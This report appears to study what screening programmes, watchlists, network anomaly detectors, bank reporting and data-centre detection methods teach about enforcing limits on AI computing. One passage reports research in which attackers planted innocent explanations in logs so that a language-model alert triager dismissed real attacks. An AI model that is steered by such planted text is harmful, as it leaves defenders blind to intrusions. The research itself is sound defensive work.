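Schneier also argued that data mining works for credit-card fraud because thieves behave alike, about 1% of US cards suffer fraud each year, and checking a false alarm takes only a phone call. Terrorist plots are few and differ from one another, so they offer no clear profile to search for. Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, who worked on information policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, reached the same conclusion in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, also from 2006. They noted that the government already had information about key members of the September 11 plot, who were closely connected to one another, and argued that agencies should get better at following leads on specific suspects.

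Schneier's figure of a billion depends heavily on his assumptions. He counted every event as a separate case, although investigators would group events by person. If the same software judged 300 million people once a year, its 1% error rate would produce 3 million false alarms, or about 8,200 a day. That is still too many to investigate, but it is less than 1/3,000 of the number in his example. Screeners also don't have to accept a 1% rate. SPOT officers flagged 1 in 13,000 passengers, and at that rate a yearly check of 300 million people would flag about 63 a day.

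A high enough threshold can therefore keep the number of alarms manageable, as it did in the airport programme. But the programme had no valid profile of terrorists and no evidence that it could still detect them at that threshold. Its record supports Schneier's point about variety more than his arithmetic.

The harm also depends on what would happen without the filter. *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier, 2012) criticised another programme meant to detect hostile intent at airports. One reader replied that airports already search everyone, so a filter that cleared 95% of passengers and sent the rest for the usual search would be an improvement, even if nearly everyone it flagged was innocent. Another reader answered that this works only if the cleared group contains no terrorists. The second reader's argument is stronger, because a filter used to remove checks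 needs a high detection rate, which TSA could not demonstrate.

### Starting from a known suspect

Jonas and Harper's alternative has a clear mathematical advantage, because a suspect's contacts are much more likely than strangers to be involved. Suppose every phone has 75 contacts and none overlap. One suspect's phone then leads to 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third. Suppose also that there is one accomplice at each step, and that investigators have a test that detects 99% of accomplices and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

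Among the direct contacts, the test has a precision of about 57%. This falls to 1.7% at the second step and 0.02% at the third. Applying the same test to 300 million people, 1,000 of them terrorists, would give a precision of 0.03%, so by the third step investigators have lost the advantage of starting with a suspect.

The NSA's phone programmes followed links from suspects, so their poor results are not evidence against looking for patterns in everyone's data. If anything, they count against the most optimistic version of Jonas and Harper's alternative. Following links was useful, but investigators could usually do it with ordinary requests for particular records, without a database of everyone's calls. The method also can't find a plotter who has no traceable connection to a suspect.

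Deterrence is harder to assess, because an attacker who gave up in advance would not appear in any of these figures. TSA said that one purpose of SPOT was to discourage terrorists, and that success of this kind is difficult to prove. GAO agreed that it is difficult but still wanted measures that TSA could tie to better security. The programme did not keep the 16 people whose trips GAO traced from flying, though they may not have known about it or thought they had anything to fear from it.

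### Which lessons apply to AI monitoring

A monitor looking for secret AI projects would have no past violations to learn from, so it would have to guess at the signs of one, as TSA guessed at the signs of a terrorist. It could easily collect a long list of plausible but untested indicators. Violators would also adapt to avoid detection, and a government hiding a data centre has far more money and expertise for this than a terrorist cell.

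Schneier's objection about variety is weaker for AI, at least at large sites. Terrorist plots have little in common, but big training runs all need many chips and a lot of electricity, and they usually take weeks or months. Companies carry out lawful runs all the time, so engineers can learn from many examples what training looks like. Telling a forbidden run from a permitted one is harder, since the two may differ only in size or in whether the operator declared the run.

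The greatest difference is in how many cases have to be screened. SPOT airports handled 2 billion boardings in just over four years, while data centres above 10 MW number only in the hundreds or low thousands. A detector as crude as the polygraph at its low threshold, flagging 16% of innocent sites, would raise about 160 false alarms among 1,000 data centres, and inspectors could visit all the flagged sites within a year. At the airports, the same rate would have flagged innocent passengers about 320 million times.

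Monitors can also check a data centre repeatedly because it stays in one place, whereas an officer had less than 30 seconds to judge a passenger who would soon be gone. Monitors can photograph the building every month and compare its power use with last year's. If they wrongly dismiss a site, they can correct the mistake later, provided that the new evidence does not miss the same thing as the old.

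These advantages shrink when monitors search for smaller sites, which have far more look-alikes, or for people. Interviewers trying to find a dishonest researcher among tens of thousands would face much the same odds as the polygraph examiners. In both cases, a monitor would do better to start from a lead, such as a missing shipment of chips, and follow it for only a step or two.

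## What watchlists did to those placed on them

A watchlist names people an agency already suspects, so the share of real offenders should be higher on it than among airline passengers in general. But a name can stay on the list after the agency no longer suspects the person, and officials who have never seen the evidence act on the listing. A monitor for dangerous AI development would probably keep similar lists of developers, chip buyers or researchers.

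The best-documented case is the US terrorist watchlist. The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, built it from at least a dozen lists after President Bush ordered their merger in 2003.

### From nomination to removal

An entry starts with a nomination. FBI agents must nominate every subject of an international terrorism investigation, even a preliminary one to find out whether the person has any link to terrorism. Analysts then check the nomination against a standard of reasonable suspicion, which requires some specific facts but less evidence than an arrest. The center sends identifying details, without the evidence, to the systems that border officers, visa officials and police use.

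Those systems compare names. In 2007 a record needed only part of a name and one other detail, such as a date of birth. When a name seems to match, the officer calls the center, whose staff try to confirm the person's identity. The consequences range from a few extra questions to a refused visa or, for people on the no-fly list, a ban on boarding. Agents are supposed to update the record as they learn more and, usually, to remove it when they close the case.

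Two audits by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found errors at every step. *Follow-Up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) tested records in the central database. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) followed 216 investigations at three FBI field offices, which may not be typical of other offices.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the auditors found |
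|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Agents leave a suspect off or act late | No nomination in 15% of investigations; 78% of nominations late |
| Standard of suspicion | Reviewers accept an entry without evidence | One FBI division sent many names with little or no sign of a link to terrorism |
| Matching | An officer stops the wrong person | 43% of calls to the center concerned someone who was not on the list |
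| Consequence | The record gives officers the wrong instructions | 5 of 105 records |
| Review | Agents do not add new facts | Agents failed to add a newly found passport number or similar detail in 8 of 12 cases |
| Removal | The entry outlasts the suspicion | 8% of closed cases still on the list against FBI policy; 72% removed late |

### Wrong matches and wrong listings

An innocent traveller may be stopped because they resemble someone on the list (a wrong match) or because they are on the list but should not be (a wrong listing). Better identifying details reduce wrong matches but not wrong listings.

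Wrong matches are easier to count. The center logged more than 99,000 calls between December 2003 and May 2007. Its staff confirmed a match in 53.4% of them, ruled one out in 43.4% and could not tell in the rest. The 53.4% is far higher than the precision of any terrorism screening programme in the previous section, but the task was easier, because a confirmed match meant only that officers had found someone on the list, whether or not that person was a terrorist.

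To count wrong listings, auditors would need to know who is really dangerous. The 2007 audit's best-known finding is that 38% of 105 records contained errors, most of which were inconsistent identifying details. Such errors can cause wrong matches or let a suspect through, but the figure does not measure how many people were wrongly listed.

In July 2006, the center began reviewing the 71,872 records on the no-fly list against new guidance. It recommended moving 22,412 to a list for extra screening and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. So about 38% of the original records did not justify a flying ban, including 7% that did not justify extra screening either. The auditors tested 15 of the reviewed records and found no data errors, which suggests that a thorough review can correct errors that routine checks miss.

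The center found that 45% of the records behind complaints needed changing or deleting, although people who complain are more likely than others to have a faulty record. The two kinds of error can also occur together. The 2009 audit found that officers had mistaken at least one traveller for a former suspect whose name should already have been removed from the list.

### Nine years to trace a mistake on a form

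Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, tried to fly from San Francisco in January 2005. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the no-fly list. An FBI agent had added her to the list by mistake two months earlier. The form asked him to tick the lists on which she should not appear, and he filled it in the opposite way.

Officials let her fly the next day, but the State Department revoked her student visa that month. She sued in 2006, and in 2009 the department refused her a new visa. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013. By the trial that December, the government had conceded that she was no threat to national security. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, the judge ruled for her in January 2014 and ordered the government to correct its records. He compared a watchlist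 entry like hers to a bad credit report that never goes away, because it spreads from one database to the next. Parts of the ruling released later showed that officials had put her back on the main watchlist in 2009, under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard.

Most people who complain never get to question the agent. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, found that the redress programme does not tell travellers why officers keep stopping them or whether a complaint has changed their status. The programme also does not tell Congress how many errors it finds. However, after a court found the earlier process for the no-fly list unconstitutional, the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on that list.

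Travellers cannot easily tell whether a watchlist is the reason they were screened. The staff counted at least 22 reasons for extra screening, and most of the screenings that TSA selects in advance are random. Keeping the reason secret protects investigations, but it also prevents the person who knows most about an error from pointing it out. *FBI Improperly Surveilled Catholic School Teacher for Two Years, Senate Report Details* (Lucas, 2026) describes a more recent case from Senate documents, in which the FBI monitored a Texas teacher for nearly two years on unverified information.

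### Why the list grew

The table combines figures from the audits, the Inspector General's Senate testimony (Fine, 2007, *Watching the Watchlist*), the 2023 Senate report, and Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. One person may have several records, for instance under different aliases.

| Date | Records | People |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | about 150,000 | no figure |
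| July 2004 | about 225,000 | about 170,000 |
| April 2007 | 724,442 | about 300,000 |
| Late 2008 | over 1.1 million | about 400,000 |
| November 2022 | about 1.8 million | no figure |
| January 2025 (report date) | no figure | over 1 million |

Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) gives a higher figure, from a CBS investigation, but it may count records rather than people. The 2025 count comes from PCLOB, the oversight board that reviewed the phone-records programme. By April 2026 the board had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

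Some of the growth reflects better sharing between agencies, and some may reflect an increase in the number of terrorists. But officials also have a strong incentive to add names. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about five weeks earlier. Officials had entered his name in the classified database that feeds the watchlist, but the information did not meet the standard for the watchlist itself, so he was not on the no-fly list. He also still had a valid US visa.

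That mistake was public, and the government responded by making it easier to list people. Wrong listings are mostly secret, and few officials have to answer for them. Even an official who weighs both errors honestly may list many innocent people. If leaving off a terrorist is 1,000 times as bad as listing someone innocent, it makes sense to list anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a terrorist. If most people on the list were close to that threshold, then even without any clerical errors, nearly all of them would be innocent.

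Lengthening a watchlist by loosening the standard of suspicion does not fix failures to submit names or share records. The 2009 audit found that the FBI had failed to list some suspects and had listed others late, and that people with matching names had crossed or tried to cross the US border in the meantime. One agent said he had forgotten the paperwork. The 2007 audit found 20 records that had not reached all the screening systems they should have.

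### How small error rates accumulate

Suppose a list always has 100,000 people who belong on it, because new suspects replace those who leave. Each year investigators clear 2% of them, or 2,000 people, whose entries are wrong from then on. Once the list has settled down,

wrong entries = new wrong entries a year × average years before removal

At a yearly error rate of 2%, the number of wrong entries depends on how long they stay on the list. If they stay for ten years on average, there will eventually be 20,000 of them, or 17% of the list. If officials remove them after an average of 60 days, there will be about 330, or 0.3%. If nobody ever removes them, the total keeps growing and reaches 40,000, or 29% of the list, after 20 years.

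At the FBI, names that agents forgot to remove mattered more than names they removed late. In the 2009 audit's sample of 85 closed cases, agents removed 61 names late, after 60 days on average, which adds up to about ten years of listing. Another seven names were still on the list against FBI policy. If each stayed for five years, as one former suspect's name nearly did, they would add up to 35 years.

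A follow-up audit in 2014 found that the FBI had improved but still took about 78 days to remove people who were not under investigation and no longer seemed a threat, according to Courthouse News. In 2023 security officials told CBS that some people on the list should probably come off, but that the center had too few staff to check every file regularly, Axios reported. An AI monitor could avoid relying on spare staff time by making each entry expire unless an analyst renews it with current evidence. This could drop a real violator through neglect, so analysts would need a warning before the most serious entries expired.

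### Quiet Skies

TSA's Quiet Skies programme used software to pick out travellers whose trips fitted certain patterns, although they were not on the terrorist watchlist. Air marshals then followed them through airports and on flights. Travellers stayed on the Quiet Skies list for at most 90 days or three encounters, which limited how long each mistake lasted but did not improve the selection. TSA told Congress in 2018 that marshals had followed about 5,000 Americans in the preceding months and found none who deserved further investigation.

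TSA defended the programme by comparing its marshals to a police officer posted on a corner where trouble is more likely. The comparison holds only if the travel patterns indicate trouble. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that TSA had no adequate measures of whether the programme worked.

Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. She said that it cost about $200 million a year, that it had not stopped a single terrorist attack, and that the previous administration had used it to watch political opponents and spare its friends. Marshals had followed Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman and critic of that administration, in 2024. The lack of foiled attacks is weak evidence by itself that the programme failed, because attackers are so rare that even a good filter might not flag one for years. But without a valid measure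 of success, the programme was hard to defend against objections to its cost or the suspicion of political misuse.

### Lists of firms

The closest precedent for listing AI developers or chip buyers is the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department uses to restrict exports to foreign companies, institutions and people. It includes AI developers such as the Chinese company Zhipu, added in January 2025. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed firm with the goods its entry covers, and the department's default is often to refuse.

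The department needs reasonable cause, with specific facts, to believe that a firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The firm need not have broken any law. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add a firm by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A firm can ask for removal in writing, but it cannot appeal administratively if the committee refuses.

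These voting rules make mistaken listings hard to undo. Suppose four agencies vote independently and each judges an innocent firm correctly 80% of the time. There is a less than 3% chance that at least three wrongly vote to list it. But once the firm is on the list, there is only a 41% chance that all four vote to remove it. Real agencies share intelligence, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A single agency that keeps objecting can also block removal indefinitely.

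Unlike the terrorist watchlist, the Entity List is public, so a firm knows that it is listed and can contest the decision. Violators also know, and can buy through a subsidiary or a new company instead. The department listed Inspur, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not add several of its subsidiaries until March 2025. In 2024 it began listing some Hong Kong addresses that shell companies had used. Listing an address makes evasion harder, but it can also catch lawful firms located there, much as name matching catches innocent travellers. A monitor that can trace chips by serial number would have less need to list whole addresses.

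The department also keeps an Unverified List of firms whose use of US goods it has been unable to check. A firm can get off this list once officials complete the check, so it knows what evidence would clear it. This suits AI monitoring better than a list that treats an unanswered question as a sign of guilt. But the check may depend on the firm's government. Under a 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, the department starts the process of adding the firm to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the firm to the Entity List. A firm can therefore face the Entity List's heavier restrictions because its government kept inspectors out, regardless of its own conduct.

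## What anomaly detection achieved in computer networks and banks

Unlike a watchlist, anomaly detection doesn't need a suspect to start from. Software learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags whatever departs from it. The older method, signature detection, looks for patterns that experts already associate with wrongdoing, such as the code of a known virus, so it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection might catch them, which makes it useful to a monitor with no past violations to study. But it also flags harmless oddities, and a patient attacker can gradually train it to treat an attack as normal.

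### Axelsson's calculation

In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how low a false-alarm rate a computer network would need. He imagined a small office whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two break-in attempts occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every attack and wrongly flags 1 innocent event in 100,000, then

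precision = (0.00002 × 1) / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 67%

Axelsson thought a detection rate of 70% more realistic. The table extends his calculation to other false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate, per innocent event | False alarms a day | Precision if all attacks are detected | Precision if 70% are detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
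| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

One security officer might have time to look at 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so when 98% were false. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most stop trusting a warning device once half its alarms are false. This is called alarm fatigue, and intruders can exploit it. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

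He then compared his requirement of 1 in 100,000 with published tests, using the most favorable result from each. Everything he classed as anomaly detection raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The best signature detectors came close to meeting the requirement, but they did much worse on previously unseen attacks.

A treaty monitor could face similar volumes. If it took a power reading every five minutes at 1,000 data centres, it would have 288,000 readings a day. Even at Axelsson's demanding false-alarm rate, it would get about three false alarms a day, or roughly 1,050 a year, possibly in a year with no violations. Judging each site on a month of readings would reduce the number of decisions but delay warnings.

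### Why laboratory results did not carry over

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators rarely used detectors that learn normal behaviour, despite extensive research on them. Paxson had created the network monitor now called Zeek, so he knew the problems operators faced.

Normal network traffic varies enormously. Volumes jump, new applications appear, and faulty machines send strange but harmless data. Averaging over hours smooths out the variation but can hide a short attack. Detectors can also fail when they are trained on too narrow a range of normal examples. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a model to recognise malicious programs. It wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar development tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools it had never encountered. A new generation of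 AI chips, or a new way of training models, could similarly raise a treaty monitor's false-alarm rate.

Errors also do more harm than in most uses of machine learning. Every false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single miss may expose the whole network, whereas a bad book recommendation loses a shop almost nothing. Researchers also had few realistic examples to learn from, because companies seldom share records of their traffic or of successful attacks. Spam filters, by contrast, can train on millions of labelled messages. Many researchers therefore relied on simulated military network traffic from 1998 and 1999.

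Sommer and Paxson's most general objection was that unusual activity is not necessarily hostile. File sharing may be routine at a university and a breach of policy at a bank, and no statistic computed from the traffic can show which rule applies. Likewise, a sudden rise in a data centre's power use might come from a forbidden training run, a permitted one or a new customer.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

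Large organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which to pursue. The often-repeated claim that 99% of these alarms are false was one analyst's estimate, which supplied the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres and found that many of the alarms people called false were "benign triggers". The detector had correctly found what it was built to find, but there was a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the company had decided to keep. A better detector would not remove these alarms, because the detections are already correct.

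The best count of network alarms by cause comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where analysts used Zeek with their own rules. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers the center's alarms from December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
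| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

More than a quarter of the other 99.99% of alarms came from real attempts that the centre blocked automatically, so they were not all false. The 1,114 alarms came from only three attacks, one of which set off 1,101 of them. Outside firms testing the centre's defences set off 2.7 million of the benign alarms. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up as a test and not documented.

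Despite their number, the network alarms missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and the centre learned of two of these four from the owners of the affected accounts. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they show that a system can produce more alarms than its analysts can handle and still miss a substantial share of attacks.

Other counts differ widely. According to SC Media, the security firm Arctic Wolf found that 71% of the alerts its customers received in the year to April 2025 were false alarms. A firm that filters alarms before passing them on should report a lower figure than a centre that logs every scan, so neither figure shows how good detectors are in general.

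The workload is a problem under any definition. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a vendor sponsored, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. It reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. In 2013 new software at the US retailer Target detected malware that was stealing customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed on the alarm, but the security team in Minneapolis did nothing, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many security centres do the same because they don't trust their detectors to act alone.

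### What AI triage changed

By 2026 AI was doing some of this sorting. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. In one of the better field results, the system described in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) cut the alerts shown to analysts in a working centre by 61% over six months, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. This saved a lot of labour but improved precision only modestly. If 1% of the alerts were real before filtering, about 2.5% would be afterwards.

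AI agents that search the logs have had mixed results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,247 alarms, 225 of which came from attacks. Five standard designs dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alarms. One common mistake was to treat an empty search as evidence that the alarm was false, when the agent might have searched in the wrong place. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third demands stronger evidence for dismissing an alarm than for passing it on. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alarms and sent 18.4% of all alarms to analysts.

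That works out at about 218 true alarms and 12 false ones, a precision of 95%. But attacks made up 18% of the sample, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.8%. The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have beaten the new system without AI by forwarding only the alarms from those two rules.

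In Canale's simulation of a large technology company, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received but dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Attackers could make it dismiss more by planting innocent explanations in the data it read. Results were better when software first combined weak signals about connected people and machines, and sent the most serious cases to analysts regardless of the model's output. With the language model Gemini 4 reviewing the rest, this system found 61% of attacks at about six false alarms a day. It found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had held back during tuning, a test closer to the situation of a monitor that has never seen a violation.

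There is still little field evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that few had tested their systems in working security operations centres.

### Suspicious-transaction reports

Banks similarly screen payments for money laundering, but the law requires them to report suspicious activity to a government financial intelligence unit. Software compares payments with preset rules and with what the bank expects from each customer. Staff review the alarms and report any activity they still find suspicious. The US unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

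Few reports lead directly to an investigation. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities in the European Union investigated about 10% of reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They had reviewed some 16 million alarms and filed about 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports prompted a follow-up from law enforcement. These figures suggest one follow-up for every 625 alarms, but this estimate is rough because one report can cover several alarms and investigators may use a report without contacting the bank.

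GAO examined 11 banks in 2020 and estimated that complying with the anti-money-laundering law took between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses. Customers can also be harmed, because a bank may close an account it has repeatedly reported. US and UK law generally forbid the bank to tell the customer about a report, so an innocent person may lose an account without learning what they need to explain. Nobody publishes a reliable count of closures that followed a false alarm.

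Banks have good reason to report too much. US law protects them from civil liability for filing a report, but failing to file can be expensive. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion after admitting serious failures in its monitoring. If a report costs $500 to prepare and failing to report a real case brings an expected penalty of $500,000, a bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being criminal. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, uses a model to show that excessive fines can make reports less informative, because the authorities can no longer tell which ones the bank takes seriously. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example above, a $4,500 fee would raise the reporting threshold to 1 in 100, though it would also discourage some useful reports.

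A treaty that fined cloud companies only for failing to report suspicious customers would create the same incentive. Companies would have little reason to investigate a doubtful case themselves if they could avoid a fine by reporting it.

Defenders of bank reporting say it shouldn't be judged by the share of reports that start a case, because investigators use the reports as a searchable archive. A report that means little when it arrives may later connect a suspect to an unknown account. GAO surveyed six federal law-enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. Such wide use is evidence that the reports are valuable, but it doesn't show how many cases would have failed without them or justify every additional report. An archive of suspicious chip purchases could be just as useful once a shipment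 goes missing, provided nobody treats an entry as proof of wrongdoing.

### Where anomaly detection worked

The more successful systems monitored targets with a narrow range of normal behaviour. Axelsson describes tests on nine privileged programs, where detectors learned the usual sequences of requests each program made to the operating system. The best came close to his required false-alarm rate, probably because a single program does far fewer things than a whole network. In Canale's simulation, the software missed thieves copying large amounts of data until it learned how much each user normally read from each database table at each hour. It then caught 29 of 39 cases. Detectors on AI chips could have a similar advantage if operators declared their jobs in advance, just as nuclear inspectors already look for departures from a plant's declared design and accounts.

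Easy checks and quick answers also helped. Schneier pointed to one such check, in which the bank asks a customer about a card payment. The customer's answer also gives the bank a labelled example. Banks rarely get such answers about money-laundering alerts, because they can't ask the customer openly and often never hear what became of their reports.

Feedback on missed cases is harder to get. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency, and network alarms did not detect it. After others exposed the case, the analysts wrote a rule for such activity. Yang and colleagues report that the rule later caught an internal user doing the same thing. Detecting such mining is much like detecting a forbidden job in a known data centre. A treaty monitor could learn quickly from its false alarms by visiting the sites, but it could write such a rule only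 if someone exposed a violation it had missed.

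## Finding undeclared data centres

An undeclared data centre is harder to catch than a forbidden job in a known one, because the monitor first has to find the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search will be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits on computing come down. A monitor can still watch declared chips one by one and follow new chips from the few factories that make them, however low the limit is. But a smaller hidden site gives weaker signs of its presence and can be mistaken for a greater number of innocent buildings. If the monitor tracks every new chip, it needs to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins.

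The main ways to find undeclared data centres are satellite images, electricity records, chip sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody tried to hide them, a monitor could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW). Detection is much worse for smaller sites. If a state does hide its sites, they think nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

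### Cooling equipment in satellite images

Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, so large data centres need powerful cooling equipment, usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of AI data centres names three features that together distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

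Cooling equipment is a good clue to an undeclared 10 MW data centre. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or chiller plants that normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. If every hidden 10 MW site had a tower, seeing a tower on a small building would have a likelihood ratio of about 33. Among a million small buildings, about 30,000 would still have a tower, though few would have a whole row of them.

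Some large data centres lack the usual external features. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

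The federation considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. The analysts caught this because they knew where to look. Epoch AI also usually starts from a lead, such as a company announcement or a news story. For example, it quickly recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centres there. A monitor looking for a secret site would have to search a whole country without such a lead.

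### The test behind the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In Clymer's test, the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the test, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were ten, finding all of them would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The four misses are also weak evidence, because they are consistent with a detection rate of up to 53% for small sites. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software might be able to detect sites well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller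 sites.

They also report no false-alarm rate, and without one nobody can calculate the classifier's precision. Software that wrongly flags 1 in 100 ordinary buildings could find just as many data centres as software that wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, but across a million ordinary buildings the first would raise 10,000 false alarms and the second only 10. "Detectable at 10 MW" therefore means that the software tends to flag such sites, but we don't know how many other buildings it would also flag.

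### Electricity records and innocent look-alikes

In a utility's records, a data centre appears as a large load that changes little between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but many innocent users also draw steady power. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of cooling and power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Innocent sites with similar power use or cooling |
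|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

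Larger sites have fewer look-alikes, but Scher and colleagues note that aluminium smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts of power.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard images and electricity records as independent, so using both should narrow the search more than using either alone. Using both helps to rule out a smelter, which uses power like a data centre but looks different from above. It helps less with a cryptocurrency mine, which also runs and cools computers around the clock and could be flagged by both methods. The 137 mines that the US government has identified have an average capacity of 75 MW, far above the supposed limit of detection.

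Secret but lawful government sites are the hardest to clear of suspicion. A military computing centre may comply with the treaty while its government refuses to discuss what is inside. Its cooling, power use and security fences could be the same as those of a forbidden site, so they would not help to tell the two apart.

Electricity records also require cooperation from the utility, and a site may generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s consume about 130 MW, and point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that generate electrical power in the low hundreds of megawatts. They think substantial covert generation may be possible. Where utilities cooperate, their data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments can share it more easily. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering cheap electricity to operators who declare their sites, which would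 reduce the number of lawful data centres that come under suspicion.

A 10 MW site will become more dangerous over time. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100 MW today. If the computing required keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, the same run will need only 3.7 MW in three years on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. With chips improved at that rate, the run would need only 0.9 MW. Tracking new chips therefore helps even with existing sites, because it makes them harder to upgrade.

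### What Epoch AI has mapped

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that in November 2025 the sites on Epoch AI's map held an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten use that figure. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The map's 96 sites have a combined 15.1 GW of power capacity for computing equipment.

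The other 54% is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritises large sites, mostly covers the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Its coverage tripled in about a year, which suggests that much of what it had not mapped earlier could be found once someone looked.

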